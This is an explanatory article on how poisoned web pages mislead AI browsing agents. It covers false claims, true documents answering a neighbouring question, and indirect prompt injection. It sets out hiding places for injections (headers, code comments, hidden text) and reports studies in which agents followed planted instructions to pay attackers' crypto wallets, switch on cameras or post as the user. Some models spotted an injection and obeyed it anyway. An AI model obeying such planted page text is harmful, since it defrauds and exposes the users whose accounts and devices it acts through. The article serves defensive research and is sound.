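# How poisoned web pages mislead AI browsing agents, and how far grounding protects them

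## How AI agents get their web content

A browsing agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly searching the web, opening pages and deciding what to do next. A person might ask one to compare insurers, check a shop's opening hours or recommend a laptop. The agent reads pages and returns an answer, and some agents also fill in forms or send messages. Strangers wrote most of what it reads, and some of them want to influence the answer. Poisoned content is text that someone places where an agent will read it, in order to change its answer or actions. Who can do this, and when, depends on how text reaches the model.

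By late 2026 browsing agents were ordinary consumer products. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reported on December 4 that Google was extending auto browse, which lets Chrome carry out tasks by itself, to a cheaper subscription plan in the US and India. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) gives October figures from the security firm HUMAN. Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of AI agent requests, with Meta's agent Muse alone at 59%, while Perplexity's Comet browser sent 3.6%. These figures measure traffic, not how many people use agents. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 and shut it down on August 9, 2026. Its notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, directs Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension.

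### The context window and the agent loop

The context window is everything a language model can draw on while it writes a response, apart from what it learned in training. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, earlier exchanges and whatever the model's tools have returned. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to working memory. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Current Claude models hold up to a million tokens. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so a million would hold some 400 pages. Accuracy and recall fall as the text in the window gets longer.

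A model cannot open a web page by itself. It can only write a request, which the software around it then carries out. Anthropic describes the resulting cycle, the agent loop, in the documentation for its agent-building kit. For a question about antivirus programs it would run like this:

1. The software gives the model the user's question, the standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
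2. The model either writes an answer or requests a tool, for example a search for antivirus reviews.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window.
4. The model reads the enlarged context and chooses again between answering and requesting another tool.
5. When the model writes a response that contains no tool request, the loop ends and the user receives that response.

A quick question may take two or three passes, and a complex task can involve dozens of tool calls. What the model reads in one pass affects what it looks for in the next, so a misleading page can influence the course of the research as well as the final answer. As text accumulates and the context window nears its limit, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary. The company warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Late in a long task, the model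 may therefore have the full text of the newest web pages but only a summary of the user's original request.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, measured how much of an agent's context is retrieved text. They ran two agents on the same 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which agents search a fixed collection of documents. They then examined the last request to the model in each run, excluding the question, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions. Document text made up 85.0% of the rest for the agent with a conventional keyword-ranking search, and 62.3% for the agent that explored the files with general-purpose commands.

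Most of this text came from documents that the benchmark does not mark as evidence for the answer. They made up 74.4% of the context in the keyword-search agent and 52.0% in the other. These documents can still help by supplying a new name to search for or ruling out a candidate. Kim and colleagues used one small model and no live web pages, so the shares will differ elsewhere. Still, an agent may read many documents before finding the few that answer its question, and any of them could contain poisoned content.

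### The search tool and the fetch tool

Most browsing agents rely on two tools. The first is a search tool, which takes a query and returns a list of results. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model determines when to search, typically using one to three searches for a single fact and sometimes ten or more for a comparison. Each result includes the page's address, its title, the date the site was last updated and some content. Developers can limit searches to a list of approved sites or block specific ones. In newer versions, the model can write a short program that filters the results before they enter the context window. Anthropic presents this filtering as a way to save tokens, and it shouldn't be relied on as a security check.

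A fetch tool takes an address and returns the full text of the page. Anthropic restricts its version to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, either typed by the user or returned by an earlier search or fetch. This reduces the risk that an agent leaks private data by composing an address that contains it. The agent can still reach pages the user didn't pick by following links on pages it has already read.

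A live fetch requests a page from its own server at the moment the agent needs it. Fetch tools don't always do this. Anthropic's tool keeps copies of earlier results to avoid repeated requests, and the company notes that the returned text may not match the latest version of the page.

### How a search engine finds and ranks pages

A search tool looks through a search index rather than the live web. The index is a store of pages that a company crawled in advance and ranks for each query. Google explains the process in a guide for website owners.

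The work starts with crawling. There is no central register of web pages, so Google's crawler, a program called Googlebot, finds new pages by following links from pages it has already found and by reading lists that site owners submit. It downloads the text, images and videos, and runs any code on the page much as a browser would, since many sites use code to load their text. Site owners can keep the crawler out of some or all of their pages.

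In the next stage, indexing, Google's software analyses a page's text, title and image descriptions. It groups pages with similar content, picks the most representative page of each group, and may store what it has collected in the index. Many pages never enter the index, and Google gives low quality as one reason.

When somebody enters a query, the search engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the user's location, language and device. Google does not accept payment to rank a page higher. The results show each page's title and address, usually with a snippet, which is a short piece of text from or about the page. People use snippets to decide whether to click, but when an agent searches, the snippets enter the model's context window, and the model may answer from them without opening the pages.

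The process is fully automatic. Page quality affects both indexing and ranking, but Google's guide describes no step for checking whether a page's statements are true. Anyone who publishes a page that the crawler can reach may get it indexed, though Google doesn't guarantee it.

A primary index is one that a provider builds and maintains itself. The company that runs an agent may instead use another company's index. Microsoft's search tool for developers, for example, uses Bing's index, even when the model comes from OpenAI. OpenAI runs separate programs for crawling and for live visits. OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, while ChatGPT-User may visit a page when a user asks a question. OpenAI says a site's rules for crawlers may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts the visit.

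### One question through four designs

Suppose someone asks which antivirus program to buy. This is a typical job for an agent, since 85% of the requests in HUMAN's October figures went to product and search pages. Vendors, shops and swindlers all have money at stake in the answer. The same model can receive this question through quite different setups.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent reads live pages, such as a vendor's product page, a magazine's comparison and a forum thread that the user has open in three browser tabs. Rijo (2026), in *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews*, reported that Google's Gemini assistant can answer from up to ten open tabs, including retailers' product pages. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reported that ChatGPT can also read open Chrome tabs, and that in its Work mode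 it can send messages, fill in forms and download files. The user chose the pages in this example, but an agent browsing by itself would choose more by following links. The agent reads whatever text each site's server sent when the page loaded. The vendor could have rewritten its product page a minute earlier, and any member of the forum could have added a post. Pages that the public can write to, such as forum threads, wikis and comments, are user-generated content, and a respectable site may carry plenty of it.

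An agent with both tools can instead search an index and then fetch pages live. In the sequence described in Anthropic's documentation, the model searches, selects the most promising results, fetches their full text and writes an answer with citations. For the antivirus question, the ranking software might return ten results, and the model might open three of them, chosen partly by titles that the pages' authors wrote. Those authors can edit a page before it is crawled and again between the crawl and the fetch, so the version the agent reads may differ from the one that ranked highly.

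In stored-index retrieval, the system answers only from copies of pages already in an index, without fetching live pages. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes one such product in *Web Search*. The product's search operation returns titles, addresses and snippets from an index that Amazon builds and maintains, and its fetch operation returns Amazon's saved copy of a page. If Amazon has no copy, the model either notifies the user or answers from the information it has. Even when customers permit access to the external web, AWS currently serves everything from the index and saved copies.

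Such a system would compare antivirus programs using the vendor's page, the magazine article and the forum thread as they stood at the last crawl. Later edits to those pages would not reach the copy until the crawler returned. Amazon's software chooses which pages to keep and how to rank them, and the model chooses among the results, but Amazon does not write the pages. A dishonest review that was online on the day of the crawl can therefore be in the copy, and may stay there for a while after the original site deletes it.

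In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software retrieves passages from a collection and gives them to the model, which answers from them. Anyone can fill the collection, and it can consist of stored web pages. RAG differs most from the open web when it uses a closed collection, which only authorised people can add to or change. For example, a company's IT department might keep a folder with its list of approved software, laboratory test reports and technicians' notes. When an employee asks about antivirus programs, the software ranks passages from that folder and puts the best few into the context window, and the model writes its answer.

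The IT staff chose those documents, and the retrieval software selected passages from them. Only people with permission to edit the folder could have changed the text after it was added, but outsiders may have written some of it. For example, a technician might file a vendor's brochure that contains the vendor's claims. Documents can also go out of date, and answers will keep coming from last year's list of approved software until someone replaces it.

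| Design | Who can write to the source | How fresh the text is | Does a live request leave the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens live pages | Site owners, and the public where a site accepts posts or reviews | Current when the page loads | Yes, to each page's server |
| Index search, then live fetch | The same people, both before the crawl and between crawl and fetch | Search results date from the last crawl; opened pages are current unless the tool returns a saved copy | Yes, for each page the agent opens live |
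| Stored copies only | The same people, up to the last crawl | As old as the last crawl | No |
| RAG over a closed collection | Authorised people; outsiders only through documents that those people add | As old as the last update | No |

The last column covers requests to the servers that host the pages, but a user's question can still go to another service. For example, Microsoft's tool sends data to Bing, and the company states that its usual data protection addendum does not cover that data. Some products also combine these arrangements, such as OpenAI's *Web search*, which lets a developer switch one tool between live and saved content.

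### Instructions and false claims

One way poisoned content can affect a model is through indirect prompt injection, where the content includes instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user. For example, an antivirus review could include a line asking any AI model that reads the page to write its answer in rhyme. A user who asked the model for a recommendation would then receive it as a poem.

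False-content poisoning works by asserting something untrue, without giving the agent any instructions. For example, the same author might deliberately give the wrong year for a program's first release. The agent reads the review and repeats the wrong year, perhaps with a citation that correctly names the review as its source. A claim can also be false because the author has misapplied a real fact, for instance by presenting an old version's test score as the current version's.

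An instruction to an AI model is out of place in a product review, so a filter or a well-trained model may detect it. But a wrong release year looks just like a correct one, and it is the kind of fact the user sent the agent to find. A defence that works well against instructions may therefore do nothing against false claims.

Neither kind affects an agent that never sees it. Exposure happens when poisoned content is retrieved and shown to the agent, and which of the four designs the agent uses largely determines who can cause it. Many experiments skip this step by giving the model the poisoned text from the start. They then report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent gives the answer or takes the action that the attacker wanted. This rate measures how the model behaves after exposure, but not how often exposure would happen in normal use.

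## What grounding means and what it does not guarantee

Grounding means tying an answer to retrieved sources. Google Cloud states that grounding "reduces the chances of inventing content". Poisoned content is a different problem because a misled agent, unlike a model that invents a release year, usually has a source it can cite. Whether grounding helps such an agent depends partly on how the provider defines the term.

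### Three uses of the word

In the strictest sense, an answer is grounded when a cited source supports each claim in it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a tool that lets a developer submit an answer with some reference texts, which Google calls "facts", and returns a support score between 0 and 1. Perfect grounding requires every claim to follow entirely from the texts. Google's example of a failure is the sentence "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975", which counts as ungrounded because the year is wrong, even though the founders are right. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a paper on biomedical question answering, calls this strict requirement reference attribution. According to the paper, ordinary RAG doesn't guarantee reference attribution, because models often combine several passages without marking which one a statement came from.

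Providers also use "grounding" to mean restricting retrieval to a maintained index. Google Cloud lists a web index for highly regulated industries among its grounding options, and the AWS product that answers from saved copies works similarly. This restriction determines which pages can reach the model, but the model can still misreport them.

In a third use, grounding means basing answers on an authorised record, which is a document that an organisation treats as official. *Grounding agents with data*, a guide to Google's agent-building kit, ADK, describes grounding answers in "authoritative data". The options it lists include Google Search as well as an organisation's private documents, so even this use of "grounding" can cover the open web.

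Researchers who build agents that operate a screen also use "grounding" to mean locating a button on a page, a sense unrelated to sources.

An answer can be grounded in one of these ways but not the others. An agent that quotes a forum post accurately has a source that supports its claim, even though nobody has authorised the post. A chatbot that retrieves only from a company handbook can still add a claim that isn't in the handbook.

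### From a grounded answer to a true one

The argument that grounding protects users has three premises:

1. The answer matches its source.
2. What the source states is true.
3. The source answers the question that the user asked.

If all three hold, the user gets a true answer. But any one can fail while the other two hold.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, can contradict the sources they cite. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes an overview that described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. According to the cited material, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

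A source can also be false, like the antivirus review that gives the wrong year for a program's first release. If an agent repeats that year and links to the review, its answer is faithful to the page but wrong, and a tool that compares answers with their sources would find nothing to correct. Google Cloud's *Generate grounded answers with RAG* says of text that developers supply themselves, "The model doesn't check the authenticity of the fact text."

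Finally, an accurate source may answer a different question from the one the user asked. A user might ask how well an antivirus program protects a Mac, and the agent might report a score from a test of the Windows version. The test was sound and the agent copied the score correctly, but the user still doesn't know how the Mac version performs.

Checking claims against citations tests only whether the answer matches its sources. Restricting retrieval to an index or an authorised record is meant to make the sources more trustworthy, but an indexed page can still be false. An authorised record can settle some questions by itself. For example, a company's list of approved software determines which programs its staff may install, but not which program detects the most viruses. Neither restriction ensures that a source fits the question.

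### What Google's service returns

Grounding with Google Search is a service for developers building applications on Google's Gemini models. Google promises better factual accuracy, access to recent information and citations that "build user trust". The model searches if it determines that a search would improve the answer, and the developer receives the answer, the search queries and citations. Each citation contains a page's title and address, and marks the part of the answer it belongs to.

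In Google's example, the model answers a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. The sentence saying that Spain beat England 2–1 links to Al Jazeera, and the sentence saying that this was Spain's record fourth title links to UEFA, which organises the tournament. The citations contain no passage from either page. Google's sample code prints a line labelled "Cited text", but this is the model's own sentence. Google calls the sources verifiable, but readers have to open the pages to verify them.

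In older Gemini models, each citation came with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how well the source supported the claim. According to Google Cloud's technical reference *GroundingMetadata*, the list of scores is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later, and developers should ignore it.

Developers can run the separate support-score tool instead, which takes less than half a second. Its score measures how well the answer agrees with the supplied texts, although Google Cloud writes that it indicates "the overall accuracy of the response". If the only text is the antivirus review with the wrong release year, an answer that repeats that year counts as grounded, while the correct answer doesn't. The tool's citations can also be wrong. In one of Google's examples, the sentence dating the film *Titanic* to 1997 cites a passage that mentions only the sinking in 1912. The answer still scores 0.99, presumably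 because another supplied passage gives the release date.

### How often cited pages support the answers

Several groups have measured whether AI search answers match the pages they cite, and three of them studied Google's AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested the overviews on just over 4,000 difficult factual questions at the request of the New York Times. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions in September for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). All three groups used language models as judges and had people check a sample of the judgments.

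| Study | Questions | Text used for checking | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of the cited pages, except social media | 89.0% of claims |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions | The passages that Google's links point to | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | The cited pages that could be read | 56.7% of cited statements, after correction for the judge's errors |

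The methods could explain much of the spread. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages Google had linked to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page would have counted as unsupported. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may see more text than those passages. Agnoli and colleagues used a judge that was stricter than their human coders. It found support for 47.1% of the cited statements, and the corrected figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

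How often cited pages support an answer's claims also depends on the questions asked. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 94.8% of claims in health overviews, which differs sharply from the figure Agnoli and colleagues reported. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used longer questions written to resemble conversations with a chatbot.

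In the study by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages did not mention 7.0% of claims, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Some of these claims may have been misclassified because the researchers could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Agnoli and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

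Correct answers are often not fully supported by the pages they link to. About 91% of the Google AI Overviews that Oumi assessed in early 2026 were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, before Google moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that accuracy improved with the newer model, but the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google replied that the study had "serious holes", objecting that the questions don't resemble what people search for and that some of the reference answers are wrong.

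The evidence is mixed on whether better-supported answers are also more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between the two, and overviews without any citations scored about as well as those with citations against criteria written by physicians. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared how often six models cited sources when answering news questions. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and ranked third for accuracy, while GPT-5 cited them second most often and ranked fifth. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

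In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using conversations donated by 613 people and 1,000 prompts that they ran themselves. They found that individual claims received the lowest factuality scores when they matched nothing the chatbot had retrieved. For ChatGPT, such claims averaged 2.84 on a scale up to 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

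The same study shows that citations give an incomplete record of what an agent has read. The citation next to a claim supported only 30–46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14–53% matched pages that the chatbot had retrieved but never cited. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a related result by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the inside of a RAG model and found that whether it adds a citation is separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A poisoned page could therefore influence an answer without appearing among its links, and a reader who opened every link would miss it.

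Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of sources was largely independent of how well they supported the claims, so more credible sources would not necessarily provide better support. A well-supported claim can also rest on a weak source. In their data, 14.2% of the references pointed to platforms for user-generated content such as YouTube and Facebook. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a detector on pages cited by four AI search engines and classed about 16% of the unique sources as AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily false, but a citation doesn't show that anybody checked them.

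### True documents about a different question

Earlier experiments had planted false documents among an agent's sources. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Duke University instead used documents intended to be true, each answering a question similar to the one the agent had received. They call it lazy grounding when an agent gives the answer to the similar question as the answer to its own.

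One test question was how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The correct answer is 123, but one agent answered 108, the 2023 figure given in the added documents. A fact-checker would have had no reason to reject those documents, which could even have helped an agent find the right source.

The experiment compares an agent's answers with and without the added documents. Write *M* for the agent, *q* for the question, *a* for its correct answer and *b* for the correct answer to the neighbouring question. *C* is the collection that the agent normally searches, and *D* is the set of added documents. The researchers report three probabilities:

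- Clean accuracy = Pr[*M*(*q*; *C*) = *a*], the chance of a correct answer from the normal collection.
- Augmented accuracy = Pr[*M*(*q*; *C* ∪ *D*) = *a*], the chance of a correct answer once the documents are in the collection.
- Adoption rate = Pr[*M*(*q*; *C* ∪ *D*) = *b*], the chance that the agent gives the neighbouring answer.

The adoption rate is a kind of attack success rate, since *b* is the answer an attacker would want. It can be high even when accuracy barely falls, because an agent may adopt *b* on questions it would have answered wrongly anyway.

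Zhang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch (a model built for research agents), GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and ran every question three times in each condition. BrowseComp-Plus has its own fixed collection, so the team added the documents to that. For xbench, GAIA and HLE, the team's software mixed the added documents with real Google results, ranked everything by similarity to the query and gave the agents the top ten. The table gives clean accuracy, then augmented accuracy, with the adoption rate in brackets, all as percentages.

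| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| xbench | 69.3 → 52.0 (27.0) | 65.0 → 52.7 (23.0) | 74.3 → 71.0 (7.7) |
| GAIA | 66.0 → 57.3 (17.7) | 59.0 → 53.3 (22.0) | 62.3 → 57.0 (10.7) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 27.0 → 19.3 (36.3) | 31.7 → 22.0 (29.0) | 43.0 → 52.3 (5.0) |
| HLE | 28.7 → 26.7 (17.7) | 30.7 → 24.3 (15.0) | 46.7 → 44.7 (13.7) |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, with the largest drop, 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch on xbench. It fell in eleven of the twelve pairs of model and benchmark, though for five of those the 95% confidence interval includes no change. In every pair, agents sometimes gave the neighbouring answer.

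Gemini 3 Flash improved by 9.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus. One question asked for the protagonist of a video game. Without the added documents, Gemini picked the wrong company and the wrong character. The documents named the game, *Venture*, and with that clue Gemini found the right character, Winky.

A model's accuracy without the added documents did not predict how well it would resist them. On xbench, Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash started only five points apart, but Tongyi DeepResearch lost 17.3 points and Gemini lost 3.3. In a sample of one run per question, snippets from the added documents appeared in all 100 runs of each model. Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs, and Gemini in only two. The researchers suggest that differences in training, tool use or how the models keep track of context may explain the gap, but they didn't test these explanations.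 In a separate test of Tongyi DeepResearch, the adoption rate was 9% when the document appeared early in the search and 15% when it appeared late.

The team also tried a simple defence on GPT-5 mini, instructing it to keep the original question and its constraints fixed and to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. On xbench this cut the adoption rate from 20.7% to 14.3% without reducing clean accuracy, but augmented accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. The model gave the neighbouring answer less often but still got most of the affected questions wrong.

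Some of the added documents may have been false. Three people checked a sample of 40 neighbouring questions and confirmed the answers to 34 of them. All 40 answers were wrong for the original questions, so adopting one was always an error, but in up to 15% of cases the agent may have relied on a false statement rather than misapplied a true one.

Zhang and colleagues never published the documents on the web, because doing so might have contaminated later tests that use the same benchmarks. The experiment therefore measures what agents do after exposure, not whether a real search engine would index such pages, how highly it would rank them, or what difference freshness and a site's reputation would make. The researchers also did not test browser agents or companies' internal RAG systems. A closed collection could well have the same weakness, since it can contain accurate documents that answer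 a slightly different question, such as last year's price list.

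## Pages that give the agent instructions

The documents that Zhang and colleagues added misled agents without telling them to do anything. Indirect prompt injection relies on instructions instead.

### From page text to action

A word processor that opens a letter containing the words "delete this file" displays the words and deletes nothing. It keeps its commands separate from the text it handles. A language model doesn't have this separation, because its instructions and its reading matter are both text in the same context window. With the antivirus review that asks AI models to answer in rhyme, an injection would go like this:

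1. The reviewer publishes the page with the extra line in it.
2. An agent researching antivirus programs retrieves the page, so exposure has happened.
3. The software adds the page's text to the context window, along with the developer's standing instructions and the user's question. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens.
4. The model may treat the extra line as something a reviewer wrote, or as part of its own task.
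5. If the model treats the line as part of its task, the user gets a poem. If the line had asked for an action and the model had requested the matching tool, the software would have run that tool.

Developers mark the start and end of each part of the context, and they train models to give a user's words more weight than a web page's. But the markers are part of the sequence too, and only training makes the model treat them as boundaries. In the basic agent loop, no other program checks which part of the context led the model to request a tool.

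An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page. To book a hotel room, it has to follow the site's directions to choose a date and fill in a form. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) tested how three Claude models handle instructions in headers, the technical messages that a server sends with each page and browsers don't display. By default, the models noticed the instructions but didn't carry them out. When the user's prompt asked them to do as the site directed, they carried them out in seven of nine runs.

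The possible damage depends on what the agent can do, and agents often have their user's permissions. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of agent. The first runs as an extension in the user's own browser, where it can use open tabs and any account the user has logged in to. The second opens a fresh browser on the user's computer, without saved passwords but with access to files. The third runs on a remote machine and starts without saved passwords or access to the user's files, although some products let the user log in during a session and then keep that login. If an agent places an order from a logged-in account, it looks to the shop like an ordinary order from the customer.

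### The 2023 paper that named the problem

People were already using prompt injection against chatbots before 2023, but they typed the hostile text themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that once a model retrieves documents, somebody else can supply that text. An attacker can put it in a document that the chatbot is likely to retrieve, without access to the chatbot or the user's computer. The paper calls this indirect prompt injection and argues that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. It compares a model processing an untrusted page to a computer running a stranger's program.

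Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser, and instructions on that page affected its answers even when the user couldn't see them. The model sometimes ran further searches for evidence supporting the injected text, or showed sources selectively. An injected answer could therefore include citations and look well grounded.

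These were qualitative demonstrations on early systems, so they can't show how often an injection would succeed today. The paper's list of possible harms, including fraud, data theft and text that spreads from one AI system to another, was partly a forecast.

### What a person sees and what an agent reads

A web page contains more text than a browser displays. Programmers leave comments in the code, site owners add descriptions for search engines, and images carry captions for blind readers. A page's styling can also hide text. These all have legitimate uses, but an agent that reads the page's code may receive text that its user never sees. An agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person sees, and some agents combine both methods.

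*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) gives a harmless example. One version of a five-question algebra quiz contained a sixth question that didn't appear on the page but that software could extract. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra question anyway. Nobody looking at the quiz would have known why the answer sheet had a sixth answer.

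A server can also send different pages to different visitors. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had classified the visitor as an AI bot. These headers don't show that the sites treated bots differently, but a site that can identify agents could send them a different page. A user who opened the same address to check an answer would then see nothing wrong.

### Two searches of the public web

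In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of injections, had Gemini classify the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

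Google sorted the remaining pages by apparent purpose. Some were pranks, such as instructions to change the tone of an assistant's reply. Others were meant to add helpful context to AI summaries, which Google considers benign. Businesses tried to make assistants promote them over competitors, and some site owners tried to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages were designed to steal data, and others contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer.

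Google does not give a figure for how common injections are. It found 32% more in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it does not give the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. It also reports no tests on models, though it considered the file-deleting commands unlikely to work.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and validated the matches, some in groups and some individually. They counted only text that served as an instruction to an AI system, not text that quoted or explained one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample.

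Site operators wrote 80.6% of these injections. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had placed on a platform, such as job adverts, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts. Page counts can exaggerate how many people are involved. For example, 540 pages on one site carried a demand that AI systems treat the site as the authoritative source.

To study the aims of injections, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The table covers all 15,387 injections, but its rows add up to more than that because some injections have more than one aim.

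| Apparent aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

Many of the people who wrote these injections seem to be trying to stop AI companies from collecting their text. The promotional injections, about a tenth of the total, are a greater threat to a user who wants an honest product recommendation. About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as headers and comments in the code. The researchers could confirm that a person would see the text in only 236 cases.

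Many injections had been online for a long time. Of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one. This figure doesn't measure how long a typical injection lasts, because the sample excludes any that site owners deleted before October 2025. When the researchers rechecked injections in the displayable parts of pages in January 2026, 34% were gone.

Both searches probably undercount. They relied on known phrases, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and other pages behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues would also have missed instructions in images, most instructions in languages other than English, and pages that sites show only to AI agents. They describe their count as a lower bound.

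Andrews searched more recent data, but only the headers. In 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl, 30 sites had sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. The low number is more credible because Signals Corps, which published the research, sells security software for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in finding threats.

### Whether these pages work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections they had found, all worded differently. They asked 13 models to summarise the original page containing each injection. Every model received each page in four formats, ranging from plain text to the server's complete response. The researchers then read all 5,200 outputs.

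Models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The two closed commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed it in 5 of their 800 runs. Small open models followed it most often, in 4.2% of their runs overall and 8.0% of those where they received plain text. Plain text removes the formatting that would show a passage was hidden, so the injection looks like any other sentence in the article.

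The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when models received the server's complete response. However, 25.8% of those runs ended in an error, mainly because the text was too long for some of the models, so some of the apparent resistance was a failure to process the page. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

These tests measured summaries by models without tools, so they can't show whether an agent would have taken a harmful action. The injections were also fixed, so attackers could not adjust them to the model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that attackers succeed far more often when they revise an injection in response to the agent.

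### Attempted attacks and confirmed harm

Some injections are clearly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two sites that the security company Zscaler discovered. One imitated the documentation for a piece of software and told AI coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, with the payment going to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings to make agents more likely to find them.

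Zscaler ran its own agent on the sites in an isolated test environment, using 26 different models. The agent made the fraudulent payment with four of them. The sites were real and aimed at real agents, but Mascellino reports no case of a user's agent paying.

Other reports point to growing criminal interest. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of web content intended to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

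It's less clear how organised these efforts are. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint found the same wording on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, but did not regard this as proof of coordination. People can copy popular phrases from each other, as the many pranks suggest.

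Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues identify anyone harmed by an injection. They could hardly have done so, because they searched archived web pages, which don't record what agents did after reading them. Victims might not realize that an injection was responsible. Someone whose agent recommended the wrong antivirus program would probably assume it had made an ordinary mistake.

### Experiments with complete agents

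Researchers have to test a whole agent to find out whether an injection can lead to a harmful action. Shapira and colleagues tested four, including OpenAI's Operator. They gave the agents ordinary tasks on pages where they had placed instructions in areas where outsiders can add content, such as comments and advertisements. The instructions were for nine kinds of harmful action, including switching on the user's camera and posting in the user's name.

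The attacks succeeded 80–100% of the time across the different actions and underlying models. The researchers had worded the instructions to look like help with the user's task, whereas 99% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were blunt commands to abandon the task. Because the wording, models and tasks all differed, the contrast in success rates doesn't mean that agents are easier to mislead than models that only summarise.

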